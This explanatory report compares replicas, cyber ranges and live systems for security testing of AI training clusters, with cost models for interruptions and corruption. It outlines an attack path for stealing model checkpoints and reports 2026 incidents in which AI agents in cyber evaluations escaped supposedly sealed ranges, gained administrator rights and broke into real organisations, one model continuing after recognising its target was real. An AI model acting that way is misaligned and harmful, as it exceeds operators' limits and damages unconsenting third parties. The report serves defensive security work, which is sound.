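# Testing the security of AI training clusters: replicas and cyber ranges compared with the live system

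## What kinds of test environment are there, and what is each test meant to show?

A training cluster is the set of computers on which a developer trains a large AI model, together with the network, storage and scheduling software that make them work as one machine. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model, and an intruder who can change files on the cluster could also sabotage the training. A developer can test for both risks with a red team, people who have permission to attack a system as a real adversary would. The team can attack the live system (also called production), which here means the cluster in use for training, or a replica, a separate copy kept for testing. The choice depends on what the test is for.

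### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is a kind of supercomputer. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the usual layout of such machines into four zones.

Compute nodes, which are servers tuned for heavy work, do the calculations. For AI training, they contain accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A system may have anywhere from a handful of nodes to tens of thousands, connected by a high-speed network such as InfiniBand. Nodes commonly read and write one another's memory directly over this network. These transfers are fast, but they may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, in which case the kernel's protections do not apply.

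Storage is a separate zone. A parallel file system spreads files over many servers so that many nodes can read and write at once, and its capacity ranges from petabytes to exabytes. It holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights and training state that let a run resume after a fault. A thief would want the checkpoints most, and the cluster routinely writes new ones.

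Users connect through the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. It contains login nodes, where users start their jobs, and data-transfer nodes, which move files in and out. Data-transfer nodes often have no conventional firewall in their network path because it would slow transfers.

The management zone runs everything else. A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns nodes to jobs. An identity system establishes who each user is and what they may do. Monitoring software collects logs from the whole machine and alerts staff when something looks wrong. Administrators reach this zone through extra controls, such as a bastion host, which is a gateway machine that all their connections must pass through.

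According to the guide, users are often separated only by file permissions and operating system controls. An intruder who gains full administrator rights ("root") on one compute node may also have them on every other system in the cluster, depending on configuration. The file system also relies on the nodes that connect to it to enforce access rules, so a rogue machine that connects controls all the data.

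The guide is written for scientific machines shared by many research groups under different rules, and a company may draw the boundaries of its cluster elsewhere. But NIST treats the two as one class for security purposes. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) lists AI training among the uses of these systems and adapts 60 controls from NIST's general security catalogue to them.

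### Five places to run a test

The simplest environment is a component test bed, where one or a few parts of the cluster are set up on a bench, such as a single accelerator server, a network switch or one version of the scheduler. Testers can risk breaking the equipment because they can order a replacement.

A staging environment is a smaller copy of the live system that engineers build to catch faults in changes before making them on the live system. Security testers also use it. Because engineers install updates there first, it may run newer software than the live cluster.

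A cyber range is an isolated network built for people to practise attacks and defences on. The *CRIS Cyber Range Lexicon*, a draft the CRIS Working Group prepared for the US Department of Defense, sets down much of the military vocabulary used for ranges. In an exercise, a red team attacks, a blue team defends and a "white cell" sets the rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what either side may do. A grey team may supply ordinary, harmless activity that makes the attack harder to spot, though traffic-generating software can do this instead.

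Other bodies use the term more loosely. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE), covers practice, product development and tests of an organisation's security, using real hardware, virtual components or both. NIST's glossary entry for "cyber range" mentions only training. The term also has a newer meaning that can mislead readers of AI safety literature: an environment in which evaluators measure how well AI models can hack. The tests in this report examine the security of the network instead.

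A digital twin is a virtual copy that data from the real system keeps up to date. The definition in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, also requires information to flow back from the copy and inform decisions about the original. Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, report that no agreed definition exists. They cite an industry consortium's wording, in which a twin is "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity", which would allow a twin that updates once a month. Eckhart, Ekelhart and colleagues (2023), in *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins*, would even let a twin exist before anyone has built the real system, which is hard to reconcile with the use of live data. A buyer therefore can't rely on the term alone and has to ask how often the twin updates and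 from what source.

Last comes the live system, which is no replica at all.

The five kinds of environment differ in whether they are separate from real work, whether anyone keeps them up to date, and whether they include the real staff.

| Environment | Separate from real work? | Up to date with the live system? | Real staff present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test bed | Yes | Only when someone refreshes the part | Testers only |
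| Staging environment | Mostly, though it may share accounts or networks with the live system | Often close, sometimes ahead | Engineers, seldom the people who watch for intruders |
| Cyber range | Yes, by design | Only when someone rebuilds it | Sometimes, for the length of an exercise |
| Digital twin | Partly, since data flows in and perhaps back out | Yes, at whatever interval its builders chose | Usually not |
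| Live system | No | It is the standard for the others | Yes, at their ordinary work |

A digital twin's two-way link to the real system makes it useful to the people who run that system, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to attack the twin. Eckhart and colleagues say that a twin used as a decoy for attackers should have no connection back to the real system, in case the attack spreads. The same precaution seems sensible for a twin that a red team will try to break into.

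### Simulation, emulation and real hardware

Replicas also differ in what they consist of, and people use the terms for these differences inconsistently. The CRIS Working Group defines a model as any representation of a system, a simulation as a model run over time, and an emulation as a simulation that takes the same inputs as the real system and gives the same outputs. Eckhart and colleagues' glossary defines emulation more strictly, as mimicking a system's inner workings.

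A simulated network switch might be a few equations for delay and lost data, while an emulated one could be a virtual machine running the manufacturer's own software, which answers commands as the real device would. An attacker can break into the emulated switch through a bug in that software, but the simulated switch doesn't run any software of its own that could be attacked. The CRIS Working Group likewise notes that systems in what it calls constructive simulation are not open to direct exploits. Such a simulation can still show how a worm would spread or what the background traffic of a very large network looks like.

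Some parts are hard to imitate, so builders can put the real part in an otherwise simulated environment, which engineers call hardware in the loop. The term is common in control engineering, where a real controller receives signals from a simulated factory. In a training cluster, the real part would be an accelerator server or an InfiniBand switch, connected to simulated devices that send it plausible traffic.

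According to a textbook chapter, *Cyber Model‐Based Evaluation Background*, testers of operational networks often choose emulation because of its fidelity and known validity, while simulation is easier to enlarge and rearrange. Fidelity here means how closely a replica matches the live system in the respects that matter to a given test. Eckhart and colleagues complain that engineers use the word vaguely, and they split it into measurable parts, including completeness (how much of the system the replica covers), abstraction (how much detail it leaves out) and accuracy (how close its outputs are to those of the original). A replica can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might include every server but reduce each one to a stub.

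Validating a replica means checking it, for a stated use, against measurements of the real system. This is hard because builders can only compare the replica with what they know of the real system, and their knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. Matching outputs are weak evidence that a replica is accurate, because two systems can agree on the recorded values and still behave differently in other ways. *Dynamic Cybersecurity Training Environments for an Evolving Cyber Workforce* calls validation a major challenge, even though Urias, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, who wrote it, build such environments at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and are on the whole optimistic about replicas.

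### Four questions, and one stolen account

A security test can check whether a component has a flaw, whether an intruder can reach a target, whether the defenders (the staff who watch for intrusions and respond to them) will notice, or whether the organisation can recover. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and each requires different parts of the test to be real.

Suppose an intruder has taken over a researcher's account and wants to copy the latest checkpoint. The intruder logs in at a login node, finds the checkpoint in storage, gets read permission if the account lacks it, and sends the checkpoint out through a data-transfer node. An attack path is a chain of steps like this, in which every step depends on some condition.

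Suppose the account cannot read the checkpoint, and the intruder hopes to get around this through a bug in the scheduler. The scheduler is a natural choice because it acts on behalf of users and holds high privileges. To find out whether the bug exists, testers need the same version of the scheduler with the same relevant settings on a machine or two, but no accelerators, colleagues or real checkpoint. A component test bed is enough, although tests on cheap hardware can miss faults that appear only on expensive hardware. Guo and colleagues mention this in their 2024 guide as a known limit of software tests for supercomputers.

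To test whether the intruder can reach the checkpoint, the replica has to copy the live system's accounts, group memberships, file permissions, network routes and any passwords left in scripts. The theft may succeed without a scheduler bug if the researcher belongs to a group that can read every checkpoint on the system, and it may fail despite a bug if the data-transfer nodes refuse connections to unknown addresses. The machines can be represented abstractly, and the checkpoint can still be a dummy file. Eckhart and colleagues think that simulated system models are presumably enough for working out possible attack paths. But if the builders of the replica miss one forgotten permission on the live system, the test gives the wrong result.

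A test of whether anyone would notice a theft needs a larger dummy file, because a very large transfer to an outside address is one of the likelier things to set off an alarm, and a small file would make the intruder's job too easy. It also needs the researchers' ordinary transfers, or the theft will stand out more than it would in practice. Urias and colleagues ask for the same sensors as on the operational system, or at least the same class of sensor, and for legitimate traffic of a similar type. Software cannot reproduce the conditions in which defenders normally work. Defenders who have travelled to a range for an exercise know that an attack is coming, and they are not also dealing with false alarms and hardware faults.

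Recovery is the most demanding thing to test. Staff cannot undo the theft of a checkpoint, but they can cut off the account the intruder used, find out what else the intruder touched, check that the remaining checkpoints are unaltered, and resume training from one they trust. Guo and colleagues warn that backup, recovery and forensic imaging (taking an exact copy of a disk as evidence) may be infeasible on a file system of this size, and that supercomputing sites often do not back up users' data by default. A replica with a thousandth of the storage could therefore pass a recovery test that the real cluster would fail. Whoever has the authority to halt a training run must also take part, because the test is partly meant to show how reluctant that person is to accept the cost of halting it.

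### Realism against freedom to attack

*Cyber Model‐Based Evaluation Background* describes the evaluation of such systems as usually a trade between the realism of a live experiment and the speed of a simulation. For a red team the replica offers something besides speed, which is freedom. On a range the team can crash the scheduler, wipe the storage, go back to a saved snapshot and try again with a different method. (Range operators call that snapshot a checkpoint too, though it has nothing to do with model weights.)

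Researchers disagree about how much realism the team gives up in return. Some complain that replicas do not represent operational systems. Urias and colleagues reply that virtualisation is removing the old physical limits, though they allow that the complaint may hold for large physical systems that no simulation can represent. In a training cluster, the accounts and permissions are software, which anyone with access can copy, but reproducing the behaviour of ten thousand accelerators on one network may require that many accelerators.

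Tests on the live system are not perfectly realistic either, because testers must follow rules that don't bind a real thief. In the case of the stolen account, the rules of engagement might let the red team log in, look around and copy out a planted dummy file, but forbid it to use the scheduler bug, since a failed attempt could stop a training run. The team would then have to try the bug on a replica, whose scheduler may not have the same settings as the one that protects the checkpoint.

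## What can a test damage, on the live cluster or from a replica?

A red team that attacks the live cluster can stop a training run, which has a cost that is fairly easy to work out. It can also leave the run going on wrong data or altered weights, which costs far more and is much harder to predict. A test on a replica spares the run but can still harm other systems. A forgotten test environment once let foreign spies into Microsoft's email, and in 2026 AI models attacked outside organisations from environments that their operators believed were sealed.

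### How a training run stops and restarts

Large training jobs are mostly synchronous. All the accelerators work on the same step at once and exchange their results before starting the next, so when one fails, the rest have to wait. The whole job then has to restart from the last checkpoint.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed the parts of a restart at Meta. Finding a replacement for the broken machine can take five minutes if the whole job rejoins the queue, and much less if spare machines are ready. Reconnecting the machines then took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. After the checkpoint loads, the first training step can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. In all, a restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, even after considerable engineering work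 to shorten it. That figure is rough because Meta could not afford to repeat trials of this size and some of the steps vary a lot from one restart to the next.

A red team can cause the same kind of stop by crashing a server, filling a disk or cutting a link. One interruption costs roughly

C = N × p × (detection time + half the checkpoint interval + restart time)

where N is the number of accelerators, p is the price of one accelerator for an hour, and the times are in hours. Detection time runs from the failure until staff or software have found the faulty machine. Half the checkpoint interval stands for the work that the job has to repeat, since a failure falls on average midway between two saves.

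Detection time varies most. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the Chinese company behind TikTok, a failure with a clear error message takes about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. A job that hangs gives no message, and the usual communication software waits 30 or 60 minutes before it times out. ByteDance's engineers once spent more than an hour and a half tracing a single hang by hand.

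Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators that cost $2.50 an hour each, or $250,000 an hour in total. A test hangs the job, the software takes 30 minutes to time out, and staff need another 5 to find the machine responsible. The cluster saves a checkpoint every half hour, so the job repeats 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting takes another 10. The total loss is one hour, or $250,000. A crash with a clear error message might cost half that. More frequent checkpoints also reduce the loss. ByteDance's system can save one at every step, which cuts the repeated work to seconds and slows training by less than 0.9%.

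The formula counts only the accelerators' time, not the engineers' time or any delay to the finished model. For a developer that owns its cluster, p is the value of an hour's use rather than an amount billed.

### The rare accident and the likely one

A test can also do damage without stopping the training job. Suppose the red team alters a file that the job reads, forgets to restore it, and nobody notices for a week. If that week's training is unusable, the imaginary cluster has wasted $42 million. The formula for an interruption doesn't apply here, because the job keeps running. The loss is instead all the cluster time between the last good checkpoint and the moment somebody notices, plus the time to restart.

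An expected loss is the cost of an outcome multiplied by its probability. With some assumed probabilities, the sums look like this:

| Outcome of the test | Cost if it happens | Assumed probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour interruption | $250,000 | 50% | $125,000 |
| Week of unusable training | $42 million | 0.5% | $210,000 |
| Week of unusable training, less likely | $42 million | 0.05% | $21,000 |
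| Unusable training, noticed after a day | $6 million | 0.5% | $30,000 |

At a probability of 0.5%, the corrupted week has a larger expected loss than an interruption that happens in every second test. The two are equal at about 0.3%, or one test in 340. Nobody can measure a probability that small from a handful of tests, and if the true probability is a tenth of the assumed one, the interruption has the larger expected loss. Noticing the corruption within a day lowers its expected loss almost as much as that tenfold drop in probability would, and a developer has some control over how soon it is noticed.

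An accidental write to checkpoint storage can do more damage than a crash, and the rules of engagement should reflect this. Rules that forbid the red team to crash anything but let it write to that storage prevent only the less harmful accident.

### One restart among many

One more restart would hardly have been noticeable on Meta's training cluster in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. A red team that brought the job down once would have added about 0.2% to that count. Of the 466 interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated maintenance, such as firmware and operating system upgrades, stopped the job at least once a day. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent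 security patches among the routine reasons for stopping this kind of hardware.

Newer jobs run more reliably for their size. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a job that Meta runs repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the Llama 3 job had a little under 4 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The newer Meta job spends 95–97% of its time on useful training, and Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Engineers also stop jobs on purpose to change the code or try new settings. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs had 28 separate runs in ten days, some after faults and others after deliberate changes. Deliberate restarts made up 17.3% of incidents on the company's platform over three months.

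On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, failures are so frequent that a synchronous job makes poor progress. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes. If each recovery takes 10 minutes, 8 of every 18 minutes remain for training, or 44%. The actual share is lower, because the job must also repeat the work done since its last checkpoint.

The 18-minute figure may be too low, though. The paper presents it as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. Scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job, again with eight GPUs per server, gives about one failure every 50 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that puts the interval at less than half an hour for network link failures alone. If each link fails on average once in five years (43,800 hours), 100,000 links produce a failure about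 every 26 minutes.

Meta divides its cluster into 10 to 20 groups so that when a machine fails, only its group has to restart. Each group trains its own copy of the model on part of the data and regularly exchanges results with the others. In a trial with 98,000 GPUs, the whole job stalled for 3 minutes instead of 10, which Meta estimates raises useful time from 44% to 80%. A 3-minute stall of the imaginary cluster costs $12,500, plus the idle time of one group, so one more broken server is a trivial expense for a developer with a system like this.

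A red team, however, can do damage that a broken server can't. Recovery systems are designed for a few machines failing at a time. ByteDance, for example, keeps 4 spare machines for a job on 1,024, which covers all but the worst 1% of cases. An attack could instead bring down the scheduler or the storage, which the job needs in order to restart.

A test can also slow a job without stopping it or making any machine fail, for example by sending a large dummy checkpoint over busy links. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. A slowdown of that length that cut the imaginary cluster's speed by a fifth would waste $60,000.

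ByteDance once traced a slowdown in live training to a GPU diagnostic program, which had removed a setting that held the chips at a fixed speed, so they ran slower than they should. Security scans have similarly disrupted industrial controllers. Wan and colleagues write that when a failure follows a code change, engineers struggle to tell whether the code or the hardware caused it. A security test running at the time adds a third possible cause.

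### Corruption that nobody notices

Hardware faults corrupt training runs even when no red team is testing the cluster. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of its Llama 3 run to such faults, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. On Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and similar numerical faults stopped training 37 times. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

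A careless test can leave a training job appearing to run normally while computing with wrong numbers, much as a faulty chip can. Research on hardware faults gives some idea of how long that could last.

Engineers usually monitor a run by its training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can stay close to normal while the weights drift from their correct values. The damage is sometimes visible. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) observed brief spikes in the loss and results that were no longer valid numbers, as well as lasting changes to the weights. They could limit the harm by repeating the latest training step as soon as their software detected a fault, although their largest model had only 1.3 billion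 parameters.

One machine's error also spreads to all the others, because the machines combine their gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) after each step. This makes the source of the error hard to find. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of offline tests to find the faulty GPUs in one such case, and they report that the diagnostic program from Nvidia, which makes the chips, catches only 70% of these faults.

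A developer could protect training against faults constantly, but this would slow it down. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults into the training of two small models, and their method kept training close to normal while adding 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. If the method works as well on large models, the extra time would cost between $4,000 and $17,000 an hour on the imaginary cluster. A week of protection would cost at least $690,000, far more than the expected loss of $210,000 from the test, so it would make sense only if the developer also wanted it for ordinary hardware faults. It also wouldn't catch a tester's change to the training data, because the chips would be doing correct arithmetic on the wrong data.

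Damage to the checkpoints makes any other accident worse. If a tester spoils the newest checkpoint and the job then stops, it has to restart from the one before. With checkpoints every half hour, that adds $125,000 to the loss on the imaginary cluster. If the checkpoints have been bad for a week, the developer needs one from before then, which it may have deleted to save space.

ByteDance spreads its backups over different machines so that no single failure destroys them all, but a corrupted job copies the corruption into each backup. Staff have to know when the damage began before they can choose a checkpoint to return to. To find faulty hardware, Meta's engineers run identical training steps on different servers and compare the checkpoints, which should match exactly. If every server had read the same altered file, the checkpoints would still match and the comparison would miss the error.

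### Other users, the cloud provider and the defenders

Many teams may share a cluster. ByteDance's platform handled 778,135 training jobs in three months, and a test that overloaded its storage or scheduler would disrupt the work of people who weren't involved in the test.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, though the attackers were the company's own AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and ran them as agents, which could use a computer and take many steps without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents overloaded an internal service that supplied software packages to research jobs, and it failed late on July 4. Staff took the service offline the next day, after finding that the agents had also gained administrator rights over it.

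If the developer rents its cluster, it also needs the cloud provider's permission for some tests. The developer can authorise attacks on its own accounts and files, but not on the provider's management network or on equipment that serves other customers. Those may be the systems that a capable intruder would most like to control. If the provider refuses, the developer has to rely on the provider's assurance that they are secure.

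The defenders can do more damage than the red team. If they mistake the test for a real intrusion, they may disconnect the storage, cancel every job and start rebuilding machines, which are sensible responses to a real attack. A one-day shutdown would cost the imaginary cluster $6 million, as much as 24 of the one-hour interruptions. A developer can avoid this by warning the defenders, but then it won't learn whether they would have noticed an attack.

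OpenAI's staff made the opposite mistake when a monitoring tool alerted them on June 27 to suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. But agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. An ordinary red-team exercise carries the same risk, because defenders who know that a test is under way may mistake a real intruder for one of the testers.

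OpenAI's eventual response shows what containment can involve. From July 20 it shut down the evaluation across its systems, blocked outgoing network traffic and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, including the storage. On July 25 it stopped all training of the model mainly responsible. The cluster was used for research and evaluation, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products. The same measures on a cluster in the middle of a large training run would have cost far more than most accidents a red team could cause.

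### How a test environment lets intruders in

A red team can crash a replica without stopping a training run. The danger comes from whatever the replica shares with the live system, and from the habit of guarding test environments less carefully than live ones.

The best-documented example is a breach at Microsoft that did not involve AI. In late November 2023, a hacking group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service began trying common passwords on Microsoft accounts. The group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, got into an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that did no production work. From there it gained access to a very small percentage of the company's corporate email accounts, according to Microsoft (2024). Security staff detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, about six weeks after it began.

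Later that month, in guidance for other organisations, Microsoft explained how the intruders had got from a test account to real email. The account lacked multifactor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. The intruders also found an old test application that already had elevated access to the corporate environment, so they didn't need to break through a barrier between the test tenant and the company's own network. They used the application's permissions to give themselves access to mailboxes.

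In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to break into other systems and had reached some source code repositories. Microsoft had found no evidence of a compromise in the systems it hosts for customers.

Microsoft added that company policy would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. No one had updated the old tenant to match the newer policy. A replica that a developer builds for one test and then leaves running would fall behind current policy in the same way.

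The most informative replicas of a training cluster are also the most dangerous if an intruder breaks into them. A replica needs the live system's access rules, including any stray passwords, to show whether an intruder would reach a checkpoint. If those passwords still work on the live system, anyone who breaks into the replica can use them there. The builders can substitute dummy passwords only for the ones they know about, and the test is partly meant to find forgotten ones. Even if every password were changed, an intruder could study the replica at leisure and plan an attack on the live system. If the red team stores its findings on the same machines, the intruder could read about weaknesses there instead of having to find them.

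### Test ranges that were open to the internet

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that their cyber ranges, which are supposed to be isolated, were not. These were ranges in the newer sense, for evaluating AI models, but a red team working on a replica depends on isolation in the same way.

OpenAI's evaluation environment was connected to the internet only indirectly, through the package service that the agents overloaded on July 4. OpenAI repaired the faults it had found in the service and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through another flaw in the same service. Between July 11 and 13, in pursuit of their evaluation tasks, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its agents until July 20, four days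 after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The company had deliberately removed some to measure what the models could do without them.

Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, reports that Hugging Face then rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell leftover evaluation code from real malware. Lee had good access to the facts because he co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, but he was writing in July, before OpenAI had published its full account. Human testers who leave their tools on a live system could force a similar clean-up.

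Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the AI developer's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which it began after OpenAI disclosed its own case. In six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The range, provided by a partner company, Irregular, was connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. Neither company knew about the connection, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found the incidents in late July.

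Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so Anthropic could have run thousands of evaluations without an incident and taken this as proof that the range was sealed. A long series of harmless tests is weak evidence that a rare and expensive accident won't happen, such as a break-in at another company or a week of corrupted training.

Realism contributed to the incidents. In one scenario, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. When the model had difficulty reaching the fictional target, it found the real company and attacked that instead. Anthropic points out that ranges commonly include lifelike details, so a real system does not look out of place in one. In all four runs against that company, the model eventually recognised that the target was real but continued the attack. In another incident, a different model stopped once it reached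 the same conclusion. Human testers would probably have become suspicious earlier, but automated attack tools will follow any open connection, even to a system outside the range.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), a brief news article, reports that Meta disclosed a similar case. It also describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. This rate is much higher than Anthropic's, but Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations.

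When a red team stops a training run, the developer bears the loss, having accepted that risk. In these cases the harm fell on Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, none of which had agreed to a test. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The formula for the cost of an interruption gives zero for a test on a replica, because no accelerator in the live cluster stands idle, and it would have given zero for these evaluations too.

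In Anthropic's case, a check beforehand would probably have prevented the incidents. The company says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Trying to reach an outside address from a machine on the range might have been enough.

OpenAI's environment could have passed that check, since its network controls blocked direct connections. The way out was through a service that OpenAI had deliberately allowed, which had previously unknown flaws. To find them in time, someone would have had to attack the service deliberately or monitor what was leaving it. A single inspection would not have been enough either, because OpenAI warns that security gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Its plans after the incident include regular automated security testing of the research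 infrastructure, including the test environment.

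## How much of a training cluster can a replica reproduce?

A replica can reproduce most of a training cluster's software, network layout and access rules, and it can include a few pieces of the same hardware. It is much harder to copy the cluster's size, its users' activity and its connections to other companies. Even a good replica becomes less accurate over time, because engineers keep changing the live system and don't always record what they changed.

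A replica needs to be accurate only in the parts that the test depends on. In an example from *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins*, Arrieta (2021) tested software that keeps a car in its lane, replacing a detailed simulated radar with a simple rule that read the other vehicle's position directly. Simulating a 52-second drive then took 23 seconds instead of 239, and the car followed almost the same path. The simpler version would be no use for testing the radar itself. Arrieta does not settle how to express fidelity as a number.

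A security test on a poor replica can miss attacks that would work on the live cluster, or report attacks that work only on the replica.

### Building a copy of a network

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm that builds copies of IT networks and uses them to develop automated defences. Hammar's earlier doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), covers the same three-step method in more detail.

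The operator first replicates the infrastructure from a configuration file that lists the machines, services and connections. The platform turns each host and switch into a container, which packages programs with the libraries and settings they need. Virtual links join the containers, and a Linux module slows traffic or drops packets at a chosen rate. Links between servers carry 1 gigabit per second without losses, while links to the outside carry 100 megabits per second and lose 0.1% of packets, with bursts of 1%. Hammar took these figures from published measurements of other networks.

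The platform replaces people with programs. Clients arrive at random times, use a random sequence of services and leave. Attackers choose from a list of network scans, password guessing and known exploits, and defenders can block addresses, isolate a server or shut it down.

The last step is to add a monitoring agent to every container. The agents send measurements to a central store, with an overhead of about 6% in processor time and 1% in memory.

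Hammar's two main examples have 31 and 64 containers, and a single server with 24 processor cores and 768 GB of memory can run either. The platform deploys them automatically. Running an attack in such a copy can take several minutes, compared with milliseconds in a mathematical simulation.

Hammar calls the result a digital twin, but by the stricter definitions of that term it is closer to an emulated cyber range, because it is built from a written specification rather than live data. Another option is to copy the machines themselves. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) suggests taking snapshots of a cloud system's components after an attack and running them in a private cloud, where investigators can try out repairs. A snapshot includes changes that nobody wrote down, so it should be more faithful than a copy built from a specification, but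 it also includes every password stored on the disks.

### Hardware, firmware and software versions

Containers use the kernel of the server they run on. A red team that attacks a kernel flaw from inside a container is therefore testing that server's kernel, which may be a different version from the live cluster's. Virtual machines avoid this problem because each has its own kernel, but they use more memory.

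Neither kind of copy includes the accelerators, their firmware (the software built into a device) or the network cards that read other machines' memory directly, so tests on a copy would miss any attack through these parts. A component test bed with the same model and firmware is enough to reproduce a flaw in a single device, but a flaw that depends on how the accelerator, driver and switch work together requires a small cluster. A large live cluster may also contain several hardware batches with different firmware, and the developer has to know which of them the test hardware represents.

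Software versions are the easiest part of a cluster to copy, but matching them is not enough. *HAVE* (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026) examines digital twins that estimate how likely an intruder is to move from one machine to the next. Such twins usually rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 and in practice seldom takes the particular machine into account. A memory flaw that scores 9.8 may be nearly harmless if the program has the usual protections, such as loading at an unpredictable address. A flaw that lets an intruder insert commands may score only 7.2 but work every time, because memory protections don't stop it.

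Sammartino and Pasquini's tool runs the exploit repeatedly against the actual program, restoring a snapshot before each attempt, and uses the success rate to correct the score. On a five-node test network, this lowered the estimated chance of reaching the target by 38% where protections stopped the attack and raised it by 132% where the score had understated the danger. A training cluster would give different numbers, but a replica could also overstate or understate the danger if its builders compiled the right version of a program with the wrong options. Copying the compiled program from the live cluster is safer than rebuilding it.

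### Network layout, accounts and secrets

Virtual switches can reproduce the cluster's addresses, routes and firewall rules at little cost, but matching its network speed is more expensive. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of Hammar's internal links, an attacker would need almost four and a half hours to copy a 2-terabyte checkpoint from storage to a data-transfer node. At 400 gigabits per second, which a single link in a modern training network can carry, the copy would take 40 seconds if the storage could keep up. Defenders might therefore have time to stop a theft on the replica that they would have no time to stop on the live cluster.

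The replica's own faults can also mislead testers. *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow*, a 2018 position paper by Urias, Stout and colleagues, describes problems that staff at Sandia National Laboratories met while working with large US government ranges. In one case, several virtual devices could not reach the rest of the network. They worked normally once the team moved them onto one physical machine, so the fault lay in the range's own switches. A red team could easily have mistaken this fault for a security barrier.

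Accounts and group memberships take up little space, and a developer can export them from the live identity system. File permissions are harder to copy because the storage may hold an enormous number of files. The replica can use empty files, but it needs the whole directory tree with the original permissions, since a sample would probably leave out a forgotten folder that everyone can read. If the replica's builders give themselves broad rights for convenience, or share one administrator account, the red team may also find an attack route that doesn't exist on the live cluster.

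Secrets such as passwords and access keys should be replaced with dummies, for the reasons the Microsoft breach showed. But the dummies need to be reused wherever the real secrets are. If two live machines share a password, their replicas need to share a dummy password. Otherwise testers won't see that an intruder on one machine could log in to the other.

Links to outside systems are the hardest of these things to copy. A cluster may depend on a code repository, a cloud account, a package service and a supplier's remote-support connection, none of which can run as normal inside a sealed replica. The builders have to write stand-ins, which will behave the way they expect the real services to. Testers using a replica with simple stand-ins would have missed both the forgotten test application behind the Microsoft breach and the package-service flaws in OpenAI's case.

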